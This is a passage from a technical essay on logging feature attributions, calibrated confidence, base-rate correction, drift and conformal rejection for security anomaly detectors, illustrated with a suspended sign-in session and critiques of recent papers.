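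These contributions add up to the difference between the two outputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate why the whole path matters with the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 its gradient is only 0.034, which makes the feature look irrelevant, although moving from 0 to 1 raised the output by 0.993. Similarly, once a session is making hundreds of calls a minute, a few more may barely change the score, even if the calls are the main reason it is high.

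DeepLIFT also explains neural networks, but it uses differences instead of gradients. It runs the network on the reference input and on the actual input, compares the activity of each unit, and passes the differences back through the layers to the features. The contributions also add up to the difference between the two outputs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents the method but leaves open how to find a good reference from the data.

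### Changing the reference input

Research papers often call the reference input a baseline, but it is different from the clerk's behavioural baseline, which affects the score. The reference input affects only the explanation, so changing it leaves the score at 0.80 in the two-feature example but can completely change the contributions.

| Reference input | Score at the reference | New device | High call rate |
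|---|---|---|---|
| Known device, normal call rate | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.385 |
| New device, normal call rate | 0.05 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 100 sessions with normal call rates, 20 of them from new devices | 0.018 | 0.324 | 0.458 |

The first two rows use the single-reference definition, and the third uses the interventional one. The new device contributes more than any other feature in the first row, nothing in the second and the second-largest amount in the third. None of the rows is wrong. The first explains why the session scored higher than an ordinary one, and the second explains why it scored higher than other sessions from new devices, which might be more useful in a week when the company hands out laptops. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a failure only if somebody leaves the reference unstated or presents the result as the only correct attribution.

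Many implementations of gradient methods use an input of all zeros as the default reference, which can be a strange choice. For sign-in data, an hour of zero is midnight, and an address reputation of zero may be the worst possible. The clerk's sign-in at 02:14 would look fairly ordinary compared with a midnight session from an address with a very bad reputation, so the hour might get little of the credit for the score.

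### The clerk's session in log-odds

Many models that output a number between 0 and 1 add feature contributions on a different scale, called log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). It is 0 when p is 0.5, negative below that and positive above it. Suppose the clerk's model works this way and has a fourth feature, the reputation of the network address, which slightly lowers the score because the address has a clean history.

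| Item | Contribution in log-odds | Running total | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0.02 |
| 48 calls a minute | +2.1 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| New device | +1.9 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Sign-in at 02:14 | +1.4 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Address reputation | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The base value is the model's average output over the reference inputs. The total of 1.2 is in log-odds and converts to the clerk's score of 0.77. The threshold of 0.70 is about 0.85 in log-odds.

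The last column shows why the record must state the scale. The call rate seems to raise the score by 0.11, from 0.02 to 0.13. If it were added last, the same +2.1 would raise the score by 0.48, from 0.29 to 0.77. A log-odds contribution therefore does not correspond to a fixed change in probability. If the record gives +2.1 without a scale, a reader may take it for a change in probability and be puzzled, since no probability can rise by more than 1.

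### The fields of an attribution entry

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An auditor with access to the model and the reference data could recompute the contributions for the clerk's session from the following entry.

| Field | Entry for the clerk's session | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
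| Method and version | Interventional TreeSHAP, explainer version 2.3 | Another version may treat absent features differently |
| Model version | 4.2 | The auditor may explain the wrong model |
| Reference input | Set 12: 500 benign finance sessions | Nobody knows what the comparison was |
| Base value | −4.0 | The contributions can't be added up to the score |
| Output scale | Log-odds | Readers may mistake the numbers for probabilities |
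| Random seed | 4117, used to draw the 500 sessions | A new sample gives slightly different results |
| Feature values | 48 calls a minute, new device, 02:14, address reputation 88 out of 100 | A contribution has no visible connection to an event |
| Contributions | +2.1, +1.9, +1.4, −0.2 | There is no attribution |
| Remainder | 0, all features kept | The listed numbers may seem to contradict the score |

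This entry needs a seed because the software drew the reference sessions at random, even though TreeSHAP itself is deterministic. An entry for KernelSHAP or LIME should also give the number of samples.

The remainder matters because screens usually show only the largest contributions. Suppose the organisation kept just the call rate and the new device. An auditor would add +2.1 and +1.9 to −4.0, get 0.0, and convert that to a score of 0.50. The software would then appear to have suspended a session that was well below the threshold. Recording the remainder of +1.2 would prevent this mistake. Logging the positive and negative remainders separately, as +1.4 and −0.2, would be better still, because large contributions in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a remainder near zero.

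Adding up the contributions is a useful check for missing entries and copying errors, but it can't show that the attribution is right. If a bug swapped the numbers for the call rate and the new device, the total would still be 1.2.

### Explaining detectors that have no attack class

A classifier trained on examples of attacks outputs a score for "attack", and an attribution divides that score among the features. Many anomaly detectors learn only from normal activity and have no attack class, so an attribution can at best explain why an event was unusual.

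One common detector is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. After training on normal activity, it rebuilds normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version, so the squared error on each feature can serve as its contribution. If the squared errors are 9.0 for the call rate, 2.5 for the hour and 0.5 for the device, the score is 4.0, and the call rate accounts for 75 per cent of it. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so the record should include the actual and rebuilt values to show an analyst whether the call rate was too high or too low.

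These errors can also appear on the wrong feature, because the network rebuilds every feature from the same compressed version of the record. In *ACE*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2019) altered single features in synthetic records of office internet use and found that the autoencoder's errors sometimes failed to identify the altered feature.

Zhang and colleagues' method, ACE, is an early attempt to explain any anomaly score. Much like LIME, it makes small random changes to the event, runs the detector on each variation and fits a linear formula to the scores. LIME then uses each feature's weight in the formula as the measure of its importance, while ACE multiplies the weight by the feature's value. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feature with a weight of only 0.01 and an extreme value of 1,000. It adds 10 to an anomaly score of 50, but anyone looking only at the weights would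 overlook it. An attacker might produce this kind of extreme value in a feature that hardly varied during training.

ACE then converts the products into percentages. It passes each product z through the function log(1 + e^z), which shrinks negative values towards zero, and divides the result by the total. The percentages are easy to chart but make a poor record, because they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Applied to the clerk's four contributions, the formula would give the address reputation about 9 per cent of the responsibility for a score that it lowered.

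For one anomaly in network traffic, ACE's largest contributor was the maximum length of incoming connections, which turned out to be harmless. Following up two other contributors, the numbers of standard source and destination ports, revealed a port scan (a search for open services) that the dataset's labels had missed. The top contribution is therefore only a starting point for an investigation. The contributions also depended on the version of ACE, as the plain version gave the two port counts 3 and 7 per cent, while a variant designed to emphasise the main contributors gave them about 20 and 17 per cent.

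*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains KAIROS, a detector that examines connections between events in a provenance graph. The graph's points are processes, files and network addresses, and its links are events such as one process starting another. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from what came before. The worse the prediction, the more anomalous the event, so rare links such as a web server starting a command shell get high scores.

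PROVEX selects up to 25 of the worst-predicted events in each 15-minute window and looks for the links that the detector relied on. It learns a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each link counts, with the aim of preserving the detector's result. Dhanuka and Rastogi tested it on one attack on one machine, from a 2018 exercise run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They then removed individual links and ran the detector again.

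| Link removed | Importance | Fall in anomaly score | Alert still raised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a shell | 0.85 | 78% | No |
| Shell uses a file in a temporary folder | 0.79 | 52% | No |
| Shell connects to an outside address | 0.72 | 41% | No |
| Remote login service writes to a log | 0.12 | 3% | Yes |
| Scheduled task uses a temporary folder | 0.08 | 1% | Yes |

The first three falls sum to 171 per cent because the links form a chain, and removing any one of them disrupts the others. The falls in the two-feature example summed to more than the total for the same reason. A record of such a test should describe the numbers as the effects of removal, not as shares of the score.

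PROVEX writes a report for each window with the time range, the number of events, the anomaly threshold and the most important links. The masks can change when the software starts from slightly different values. One of its explainers estimates the uncertainty of each link, but the report leaves this out. The random seeds from the original training of KAIROS are lost, so scores may not match exactly. During the attack, 10,833 events exceeded the detector's error threshold, but PROVEX explains at most 25 per window, or 125 across five windows. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that it explained false alarms just as readily as real ones. In one window it highlighted harmless maintenance because the detector had reacted to it.

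### Two designs that write contribution records

Long lists of log lines pose another problem, since a model may turn them into features that no analyst can interpret. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *NLLog*, present a system that tries to get back from such features to readable text. It works in four steps:

1. It masks details such as network addresses and rewrites each log line as a sentence naming the component, the action and the severity.
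2. A language model converts each sentence into 384 numbers, and the system averages these over the session, giving rare words more weight.
3. A tree ensemble scores the session, and path-dependent TreeSHAP divides the score, in log-odds, among the 384 numbers.
4. The system passes these contributions back to the sentences, in proportion to each sentence's part in the average.

The result is a ranked list of up to 15 sentences with signed scores, which Ndichu and colleagues stress are only for ranking. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for the 384 numbers, but step 4 is not a Shapley calculation and can produce very large values when an average is close to zero.

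A sample record from a distributed file system shows why this distinction matters. The model gave the session a 0.9999998 probability of being anomalous. The four top sentences, two of them about deleting data blocks, have scores of +2.12, +1.81, +1.58 and +1.14. These sum to about 6.7, but moving from the base value of −14.76 to that probability requires an increase of about 30.2 in log-odds. The sample is shortened, but without a remainder, the reader can't tell how much of the decision the four sentences account for.

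Short lists can also leave out the evidence. In tests on logs from a supercomputer, the first line that the dataset labelled as anomalous had a median rank of eight. When no harmless lines were added to disguise the attack, the top 15 always included a labelled line but the top five never did, so an organisation that stored only the top five would have kept none of the labelled lines. Organisations should also keep the original log, because masking removes the addresses an investigator would want.

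Ndichu and colleagues used three public datasets, including 11 million log lines from the file system and 2.7 million security alerts. In the two log datasets, removing the top-ranked sentences lowered the anomaly probability more than removing random ones. The researchers did not run this test on the alerts, and they have not yet studied whether the sentences help analysts.

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) describes a record closer to the clerk's case. Zero trust means checking a session continuously instead of trusting it after sign-in. The framework uses eight features from the logs and access settings of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, to calculate a risk score. If the score is below 50, the session continues. At 50 or above, the user must confirm their identity again, and at 80 or above, the software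 restricts the session.

The sample record describes a session with a score of 87.3. Each row gives a feature's value, its contribution and a plain explanation, often with a comparison. For instance, the session made 847 calls an hour, compared with the user's normal rate of 201, and this contributed +0.22. The record also lists the session's normal length, which lowered the score slightly. An analyst could start checking these facts immediately.

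An auditor would have more trouble with it, because the eight contributions sum to 1.28 and the record has no base value or output scale to relate that sum to 87.3. The framework calculates its risk score as a weighted sum of the eight features plus a small term from an anomaly detector, but the contributions come from a different model, a tree ensemble called XGBoost. The risk formula gives address reputation a weight of 0.22 and a value of at most 1, so that feature can contribute at most 0.22, yet the record lists 0.31. The organisation could have logged each weight multiplied by its feature value, which would have explained most of the score exactly.

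The three largest contributions in the sample, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.22, match the average sizes of those features' contributions across the dataset. That may be a coincidence, but an auditor should check whether the numbers describe this session.

All 8,500 records in the dataset are synthetic, and Pandey and colleagues caution that the results only indicate how the framework might perform on real data. They also assigned the labels "safe", "medium risk" and "high risk" from ranges of the risk score itself. The main detector's 94.4 per cent precision may therefore partly reflect agreement with the framework's own formula.

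### Association, cause and intent

*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes a system for investigators who may have to defend their results in court. The system keeps the original data unchanged and stores each attribution with the model's settings, timestamps and hashes (digital fingerprints of the data used). Investigators can easily read too much into attributions. Vela and Pellicer state that SHAP values measure a statistical relationship between features and predictions, not a causal one, and can't prove malicious intent on their own. Practising forensic examiners have not yet tested the system.

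They also suggest that an analyst reporting a suspicious connection might describe its large data volumes, long duration and uneven packet numbers as an anomaly "consistent with" someone stealing data. The attribution shows only that the model associated those features with attacks. A nightly backup can also be a long connection that moves a lot of data, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as the backup schedule or the owner of the destination address.

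The same caution applies to the clerk's case. An analyst could truthfully write that the new device added 1.9 to the model's log-odds compared with the 500 reference sessions, but it would be wrong to write that the device caused a break-in or put the clerk's account in danger. The four contributions would be +2.1, +1.9, +1.4 and −0.2 whether a thief had used the account or the clerk had bought a new laptop and stayed up late to finish a report.

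## Recording confidence and how it changes

An attribution shows where a score of 0.77 came from, but not how much to trust it. Many log formats have a confidence field for this, but people use "confidence" to mean at least four different quantities.

| Quantity | What it describes | Clerk's session |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | The number the model returned | 0.77 |
| Calibrated probability | The share of sessions with such a score that turn out to be malicious | About 0.03 |
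| Support from similar data | How well the session fits the examples behind the model's verdict | p-value of 0.35 among known attacks |
| Confidence in the rule | How often the rule as a whole is right | Low: about 4 per cent of its suspensions stop an attack |

All four entries can be correct at once. A model can also return a high score for a session unlike anything in its training data, such as one from a contractor who joined yesterday. The score doesn't measure how much the session differs from the training data, so the software has to measure that separately.

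Query's *Detection Finding*, which documents alerts in the shared OCSF format, defines the field `confidence_id` as the accuracy of the rule that created the finding. Low confidence means the rule has a wide scope and may flag harmless activity. Two suspensions under the same rule should therefore have the same value, even if one session scored 0.71 and the other 0.99. Splunk and lmodel's *ConfidenceIdEnum* use the same definition. Cisco's *XDR Detection Findings* describes its confidence field only as "Confidence level", so a reader could easily take it to mean confidence in the individual alert.

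A separate field, `confidence_score`, holds whatever the source of the event reports, which could be any of the four quantities. A field's meaning can also change over time. In an older version of Query's schema, `confidence` was the percentage confidence in the reported severity. In the current version, it is a label such as "High" and refers to the rule. An organisation should store each quantity under its own name, with a note of what it measures.

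### Checking scores against outcomes

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 77 per cent of the sessions that score about 0.77, for example, should turn out to be malicious. An auditor can't check this from a single session, because it either was an attack or wasn't. The auditor needs a reliability table, which groups sessions by score and compares each group's average score with the proportion that were malicious.

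Suppose the organisation has investigated 1,000 sessions that scored 0.50 or more. These are all 300 that the software suspended and 700 chosen at random from those it allowed to continue.

| Score | Sessions | Average score | Confirmed malicious | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 400 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 300 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.017 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 200 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.030 | 0.72 |
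| 0.80 to 0.90 | 80 | 0.85 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 20 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.150 | 0.80 |

The clerk's session is in the group scored between 0.70 and 0.80. If the scores were calibrated, investigators would have confirmed about 150 of those 200 sessions as malicious, but they confirmed six. With so few confirmed cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent, which is still far below 75 per cent.

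Unresolved cases can add more uncertainty to an estimate than a small sample does. OCSF's verdict codes include "Insufficient Data", and an organisation could understate the true share by counting those cases as harmless. If analysts had given that verdict to 40 of the 200 sessions, the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 23 per cent.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the table in one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of sessions in each group:

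ECE = Σ (sessions in group / all sessions) × |average score − observed share|

The ECE here is 0.63, where 0 would be perfect. It depends on which sessions the organisation investigates, and would be 0.75 if calculated from only the 300 suspended sessions. A low ECE also doesn't make a score useful. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, point out that a system can get an ECE of zero by giving every case the same average value. If the software had assigned 0.022 to all 1,000 sessions, 22 of which were malicious, its calibration would be perfect, but nobody could tell from the scores which sessions to look at first. The scores in the table are much too high, but they rank sessions sensibly, since the share of attacks rises with the score from 1 to 15 per cent.

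### Correcting for the base rate

The gaps in the table may come from the training data. Suppose developers trained the clerk's model on a set of sessions in which 10 per cent were malicious, so that it had enough attacks to learn from, and its scores were well calibrated on that set. Only 0.1 per cent of sessions in the organisation's real traffic are malicious, so a session with the same evidence is much less likely to be an attack.

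The correction uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

corrected odds = stated odds × (real base odds / training base odds)

The stated odds are 0.77 / 0.23, or 3.35. The base odds are 0.1 / 0.9 in the training data and 0.001 / 0.999 in real traffic. The corrected odds are therefore about 0.030, a probability of about 0.029. The threshold of 0.70 becomes 0.02. Applying the correction to the average scores in the reliability table reduces the ECE from 0.63 to about 0.001.

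In log-odds, the correction subtracts 4.7 from every score. The clerk's total falls from 1.2 to −3.5 and the attribution's base value falls from −4.0 to −8.7, while the four features' contributions stay the same.

This correction is valid only if the mix of malicious and harmless sessions is all that has changed. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, call that change prior probability shift. They distinguish it from covariate shift, in which some features become more or less common, and from concept drift in the strict sense, in which the same features come to mean something different. In practice it can be very hard to tell how much of a model's error comes from each.

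The real base rate is also an estimate. If 0.2 per cent of sessions were malicious, the clerk's probability would be 0.057 instead of 0.029. The record should therefore contain the raw score, the corrected probability, the two base rates and the period from which the organisation estimated the real one.

### Confidence and the cost of mistakes

Whether a probability of 0.03 justifies suspending a session depends on how much harm a missed attack does compared with a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 10. If a session has probability p of being malicious, the expected harm is 1 − p from suspending it and 10p from leaving it alone. Suspension does less expected harm once p exceeds 1 / 11, or about 0.0909. At the clerk's 0.03, the expected harm is 0.97 from suspending the session and 0.3 from leaving it alone, so the software should not have suspended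 it. A missed attack would have to do more than about 32 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify the suspension. Comparing the raw 0.77 with 0.0909 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use this threshold to study how the display of confidence might affect triage. They trained two models, a logistic regression and a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), on a public dataset of network traffic called UNSW-NB15. They then compared three conditions:

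- Baseline: escalate an alert if the raw score is at least 0.5.
- Misaligned: show raw confidence and escalate at 0.7, to imitate an analyst who acts only when the number looks high.
- Aligned: show calibrated confidence with an uncertainty label and escalate at 0.0909.

For calibration they fitted an S-shaped curve to the logistic regression's scores and a stepped curve that never falls to the random forest's.

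| Model | Condition | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

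The aligned condition cut the cost by 83 per cent for the logistic regression and 93 per cent for the random forest. No analysts took part, although Chowdhury and Tanvir present this as evidence for better trust signals. Each condition is a formula that decides whether to escalate, and a study with 40 people was only planned. The aligned condition also changes both the calibration and the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.0909 would reduce missed attacks with almost any model, so the results don't show how much calibration contributed. For the random forest, even the misaligned condition had a slightly lower cost than the baseline.

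The uncertainty label had no effect on these results. Chowdhury and Tanvir added a safety rule that escalates any alert with "high" uncertainty, even if its probability is below the threshold. But they define high uncertainty as a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and every alert in that range is well above the threshold of 0.0909. An auditor could find this mistake by searching the log for escalations that relied on the rule and finding none.

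An organisation that copies the method should record the cost ratio and who approved it. It should also recalibrate on its own traffic. The test data contained tens of thousands of attacks, and probabilities calibrated on it would probably be far too high where one session in 1,000 is malicious.

### The sequence within one case

The score of 0.77 was the third that the software calculated for the clerk's session, and it wasn't the last.

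| Time | Event | Score | Change in log-odds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Night-time sign-in from a new device | 0.22 | | None |
| 02:15 | 20 calls in the first minute | 0.41 | +0.9 | None |
| 02:17 | 144 calls in three minutes | 0.77 | +1.6 | Session suspended |
| 02:31 | Equipment register shows that the laptop is company-issued | 0.58 | −0.9 | Suspension continues until review |

If the software overwrites the score each time, the record ends at 0.58, which is below the threshold. If it keeps only 0.77, an auditor can't see that an important piece of evidence changed 14 minutes later. An analyst who upheld the suspension at 02:20 acted on different information from one who upheld it at 02:40.

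The event column gives the reason for each change. The score fell at 02:31 by less than the 1.9 that the attribution gave to the new device because, although the company owns the laptop, it is still new to the clerk's account. A score can also change without new evidence, as when Elastic's software rescales old anomalies, and the log should identify those changes separately.

OCSF can represent such a sequence because a finding can have "Create", "Update" and "Close" events, each with its own time and confidence score. Query also lists an object that keeps a vendor's original values separate from customer-changed values. Neither feature records why a score changed, so the organisation has to record the reason itself.

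The organisation also needs a rule for what happens when a score falls back below the threshold. If the software automatically restores every session whose score falls to 0.69, an intruder might regain access by waiting for the average call rate to fall. If it never restores sessions automatically, the clerk stays locked out until someone reviews the case. Either policy may be reasonable, but an auditor can check compliance only if the organisation has written the policy down.

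Repeated scoring also affects calibration. An eight-hour session scored every minute has 480 chances to cross the threshold, so a long harmless session is more likely to cause a false alarm than a short one. If all 480 scores went into the reliability table, that one session would count more than hundreds of others. The table should therefore count each session once, using the score at the time of the decision.

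### New model versions and drift

Suppose the organisation replaces model version 4.2 with version 4.3 in March, and the new version scores the clerk's stored session at 0.66. The new score shows that a threshold of 0.70 now means something different, but not that the January suspension was wrong, because the rule referred to the score from version 4.2.

The organisation can measure the difference by running both versions on the same sessions for a couple of weeks and logging both scores. If version 4.3 scores nearly everything lower, suspensions will fall even though the number of attacks hasn't. Without the overlap, managers might mistake this for an improvement in security. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) similarly recommend testing each updated model in their own system on recent data before it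 goes live, and adopting it only if certain measures stay within set limits.

Even if nobody changes the model, its confidence can become less reliable when the data or the attacks change, which is known as drift. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and abrupt drift is the easiest to detect. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that watching the error rate to detect drift has limited use for malware because the true labels usually arrive late.

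Scores are available immediately, so an organisation can log their distribution each month. Suppose 0.4 per cent of sessions score above 0.50 in January, 0.5 per cent in February and 1.1 per cent in March. Something has changed, but the organisation can't tell from these figures whether the cause is a wave of attacks, a busy quarter-end or a fault in the data. It should store the share of sessions in each of several score ranges, because the average can stay the same while both very low and very high scores become more common.

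Some drift leaves the scores unchanged. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family whose features look just like those of harmless software. The model would label it harmless with high confidence, and only investigating outcomes could reveal the error.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) presents a control chart that adds up the evidence that outcomes no longer match the stated probabilities and signals when the total becomes too large. In one test, the chart signalled a loss of calibration when an image classifier trained without birds or planes was shown images of them. But the classifier's raw scores were so badly calibrated that the total grew without limit, so an organisation has to recalibrate its scores before starting the chart. The user also has to specify what kind of error to look for. Charts set to detect some kinds caught the problem,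 but those set for the opposite kinds missed it.

### Withholding doubtful decisions

Another response to drift is to let the software withhold a verdict and pass the case to a person. Transcend, a system for malware classifiers published in 2017, does this with conformal p-values. The clerk's trigger raised an alert when the p-value was low, which meant that few harmless sessions looked so unusual. Transcend instead compares a file with past examples of the class the classifier chose, and rejects the classifier's verdict when the p-value is low.

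It works in four steps:

1. The classifier labels a new file, for example as malware.
2. A formula measures how poorly the file fits the known malware.
3. The p-value is the share of known malware that fits at least as poorly.
4. If the p-value is below a threshold set for that class, the system withholds the verdict and quarantines the file for analysis.

The clerk's p-value of 0.35 therefore means that 35 per cent of known attacks fitted the "attack" class at least as poorly as this session did. The session looks like a fairly ordinary attack, although most sessions with its score are harmless.

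Barbero and colleagues call the p-value for the predicted class "credibility" and define "confidence" as 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. Suppose a file has a p-value of 0.02 for malware and 0.01 for harmless software. The classifier calls it malware with a confidence of 0.99 and a credibility of 0.02. The file fits malware poorly, and the confidence is high only because it fits harmless software even worse. If the log contained only "confidence: 0.99", a reader would wrongly take this very doubtful verdict to be among the system's safest.

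Conformal p-values assume that new files and the training data are exchangeable, and drift breaks that assumption. Transcend uses this violation to detect drift, so low credibility suggests that a file differs from the training data. Transcend doesn't guarantee that verdicts with higher credibility are right.

The original system needed a lot of computing power, and Barbero and colleagues found sources of bias in its evaluation. Their successor, Transcendent, has ways of calculating the p-values with less computation. In tests on five years of malware data, from 2014 to 2019, it performed better than the other methods they compared. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) still cites both systems as ways to withhold low-confidence predictions under drift.

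*FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to network intrusions and uses low p-values to trigger retraining. The system scored almost perfectly on traffic from ten household devices. But a version that never retrained did just as well, which suggests that the new attacks hardly differed from the old ones. Most of the attacks were also denial-of-service attacks, which flood a device with traffic, so the results provide little evidence about quieter intrusions.

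In their tests on another dataset, the system recalibrated 7 times under one setting and 3,133 times under another, with similar accuracy. This is a problem for record-keeping because each recalibration creates another version of the calibration set to identify in the log.

### How well confidence finds errors

Withholding doubtful decisions helps only if the doubtful ones are more often wrong. Herzog and colleagues tested this with the AURORA framework. They used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, trained ten classifiers on the first year and evaluated them over the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month the classifiers received correct labels for 400 apps, chosen mainly because the models had low confidence in classifying them. Some classifiers had more than one confidence score, and four versions of Transcendent brought the total to 16.

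Each of the 16 scores placed between 17.2 and 30.6 per cent of a month's errors among its 400 least confident verdicts, while choosing 400 apps at random would have found 11.7 per cent. Even with the best score, an organisation that sent only those 400 to analysts would leave about 70 per cent of the errors unreviewed.

Some classifiers were wrong more often when they were very confident. The classifier with the best overall detection misclassified 13.0 per cent of the apps in its most confident 1 per cent, compared with a typical error rate of 8.1 per cent across all apps.

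Herzog and colleagues also simulated withholding about 400 verdicts a month. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware found. For nine of the 16 scores, withholding verdicts lowered F1 on the remaining verdicts because it removed correct detections faster than errors. The four versions of Transcendent, which uses conformal rejection, did best, raising F1 by 6.0 to 7.0 percentage points. However, the test replaced Transcendent's usual way of setting thresholds with one that needs no labels.

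Every classifier's F1 fell by 0.81 to 1.61 points a month over the 30 months. In 13 of 16 cases, confidence also became worse at separating errors from correct verdicts, and one score ended slightly worse than chance. Transcendent didn't prevent this, and its ranking of errors deteriorated faster than that of the classifiers it was built on.

The decline in F1 was much smaller or absent on three older datasets, so it may not happen everywhere. On one of them, however, a classifier's confidence went from useful to slightly worse than chance even as its F1 rose by 1.81 points a month. An auditor who looked only at F1 could miss such a decline, so audits should test detection and confidence separately, by checking a random sample of confident decisions along with the doubtful ones.

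The choice of confidence score also affects analysts' workload. With two different scores for the same classifier, and identical verdicts, 12.7 and 23.6 per cent of apps were referred for review, against a target of 11.7 per cent. A record that gives only "low confidence" as the reason for referral omits which score was used, though that choice nearly doubled the workload here.

### Auditing a combined score

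Some systems merge several signs of doubt into one number. The autonomous defence system that Zhang and colleagues designed can isolate a computer or block traffic without asking anyone. One part, the "Blue Team", earns rewards for stopping threats, and another, the "Red Team", earns them for opposing unjustified action. The system then calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS):

ETS = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

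The weights add up to 1, and each component combines three measures:

- Clarity is higher when a few features dominate the explanation, when a simple formula imitates the model well near this case, and when small changes to the input leave the ranking of actions the same.
- Completeness is higher when the system has seen many similar cases, when it chose varied actions in them, and when the explanation draws on varied features.
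- Confidence is higher when the best action is well ahead of the others, when estimates of its value agree, and when the two teams agree.

The system hands the decision to a person if the ETS falls below a threshold or if the teams disagree too much.

Because the ETS adds its components, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a case that scores 0.75 on every component gets an ETS of 0.75, and so does a case that scores 0.95 on clarity and completeness but only 0.35 on confidence. An organisation might want a person to look at the second case, but the total doesn't distinguish it from the first. Some of the measures also conflict, since clarity is higher when an explanation concentrates on a few features and completeness is higher when it spreads across many.

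An auditor trying to recalculate the score would find that the design defines confidence in two ways. If the disagreement between the teams is 2, the main formula converts it to e^(−2), or 0.14, while the step-by-step algorithm converts it to 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. The algorithm also replaces the best action's lead with a different measure. Two programmers could therefore both follow the published design and build systems that hand different cases to people.

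In the published procedure, the system considers the teams' disagreement and some safety rules before it simulates or executes an action, but it calculates the ETS only afterwards. A low ETS might therefore bring in a person only after the system has isolated the computer. The log needs separate times for the score, the action and the handover, so that an auditor can check whether the person still had a decision to make.

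On a public dataset of attacks on connected devices, the system wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three other methods. This detection result doesn't show that the ETS identifies bad decisions. Zhang and colleagues report that scores tend to be high when the evidence is strong and the teams agree, but that agreement is part of the score, so some correlation is inevitable. They describe this validation as preliminary and give no figures for how often high-scoring decisions were right.

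A combined score can still be auditable if the organisation logs all nine measures, the weights, the exact formula, any rescaling constants and the threshold. The auditor can then recalculate the ETS and check that every low-scoring case went to a person. To judge whether the threshold is sensible, the auditor also needs to know the outcomes, including those of a random sample of actions that no person reviewed. If actions scoring 0.80 to 0.90 were right no more often than those scoring 0.60 to 0.70, the organisation has no good reason to let the higher-scoring actions bypass review.

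## Reasons and confidence reported by language models

Suppose the organisation also gives the clerk's alert to a language model, which labels the sign-in malicious, states a confidence of 0.90 and adds that the device is new and the call rate is high. An analyst can read this much faster than a list of log-odds, but the reasons aren't a record of the calculation behind the verdict. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far, and it writes its reasons in the same way. The reasons can influence the verdict only if the model writes them first, and even then, parts of the input that they leave out can influence it too.

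The 0.90 may also be text, if the model wrote those digits. Alternatively, software can read the probability that the model assigned to the token "malicious" before generating it. This number comes from the model's calculation, but it measures how likely the model was to produce that word, which may not match how often such verdicts are right.

Confidence computed from token probabilities can differ widely from written confidence, even for one model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested both on Google's Gemma4-8B. On synthetic emergency-room notes, the calibration error was 0.003 for token probabilities and 0.163 for written confidence. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, written confidence was better calibrated, with an error of 0.039 compared with 0.286 for token probabilities. A log that records "confidence: 0.90"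 should therefore also record where the number came from.

### Evidence copied word for word

One way to make a model's reasons easier to check is to restrict what it can write. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* does this for Modbus, a protocol that industrial equipment uses to exchange measurements and commands. The software reduces each message to six fields: its direction, the type of command, the device concerned, the length, the time since the previous message and any error code. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then handles the message in two passes:

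1. The model labels the message "normal" or "critical" and adds a confidence and a one-sentence rationale. The label is now final.
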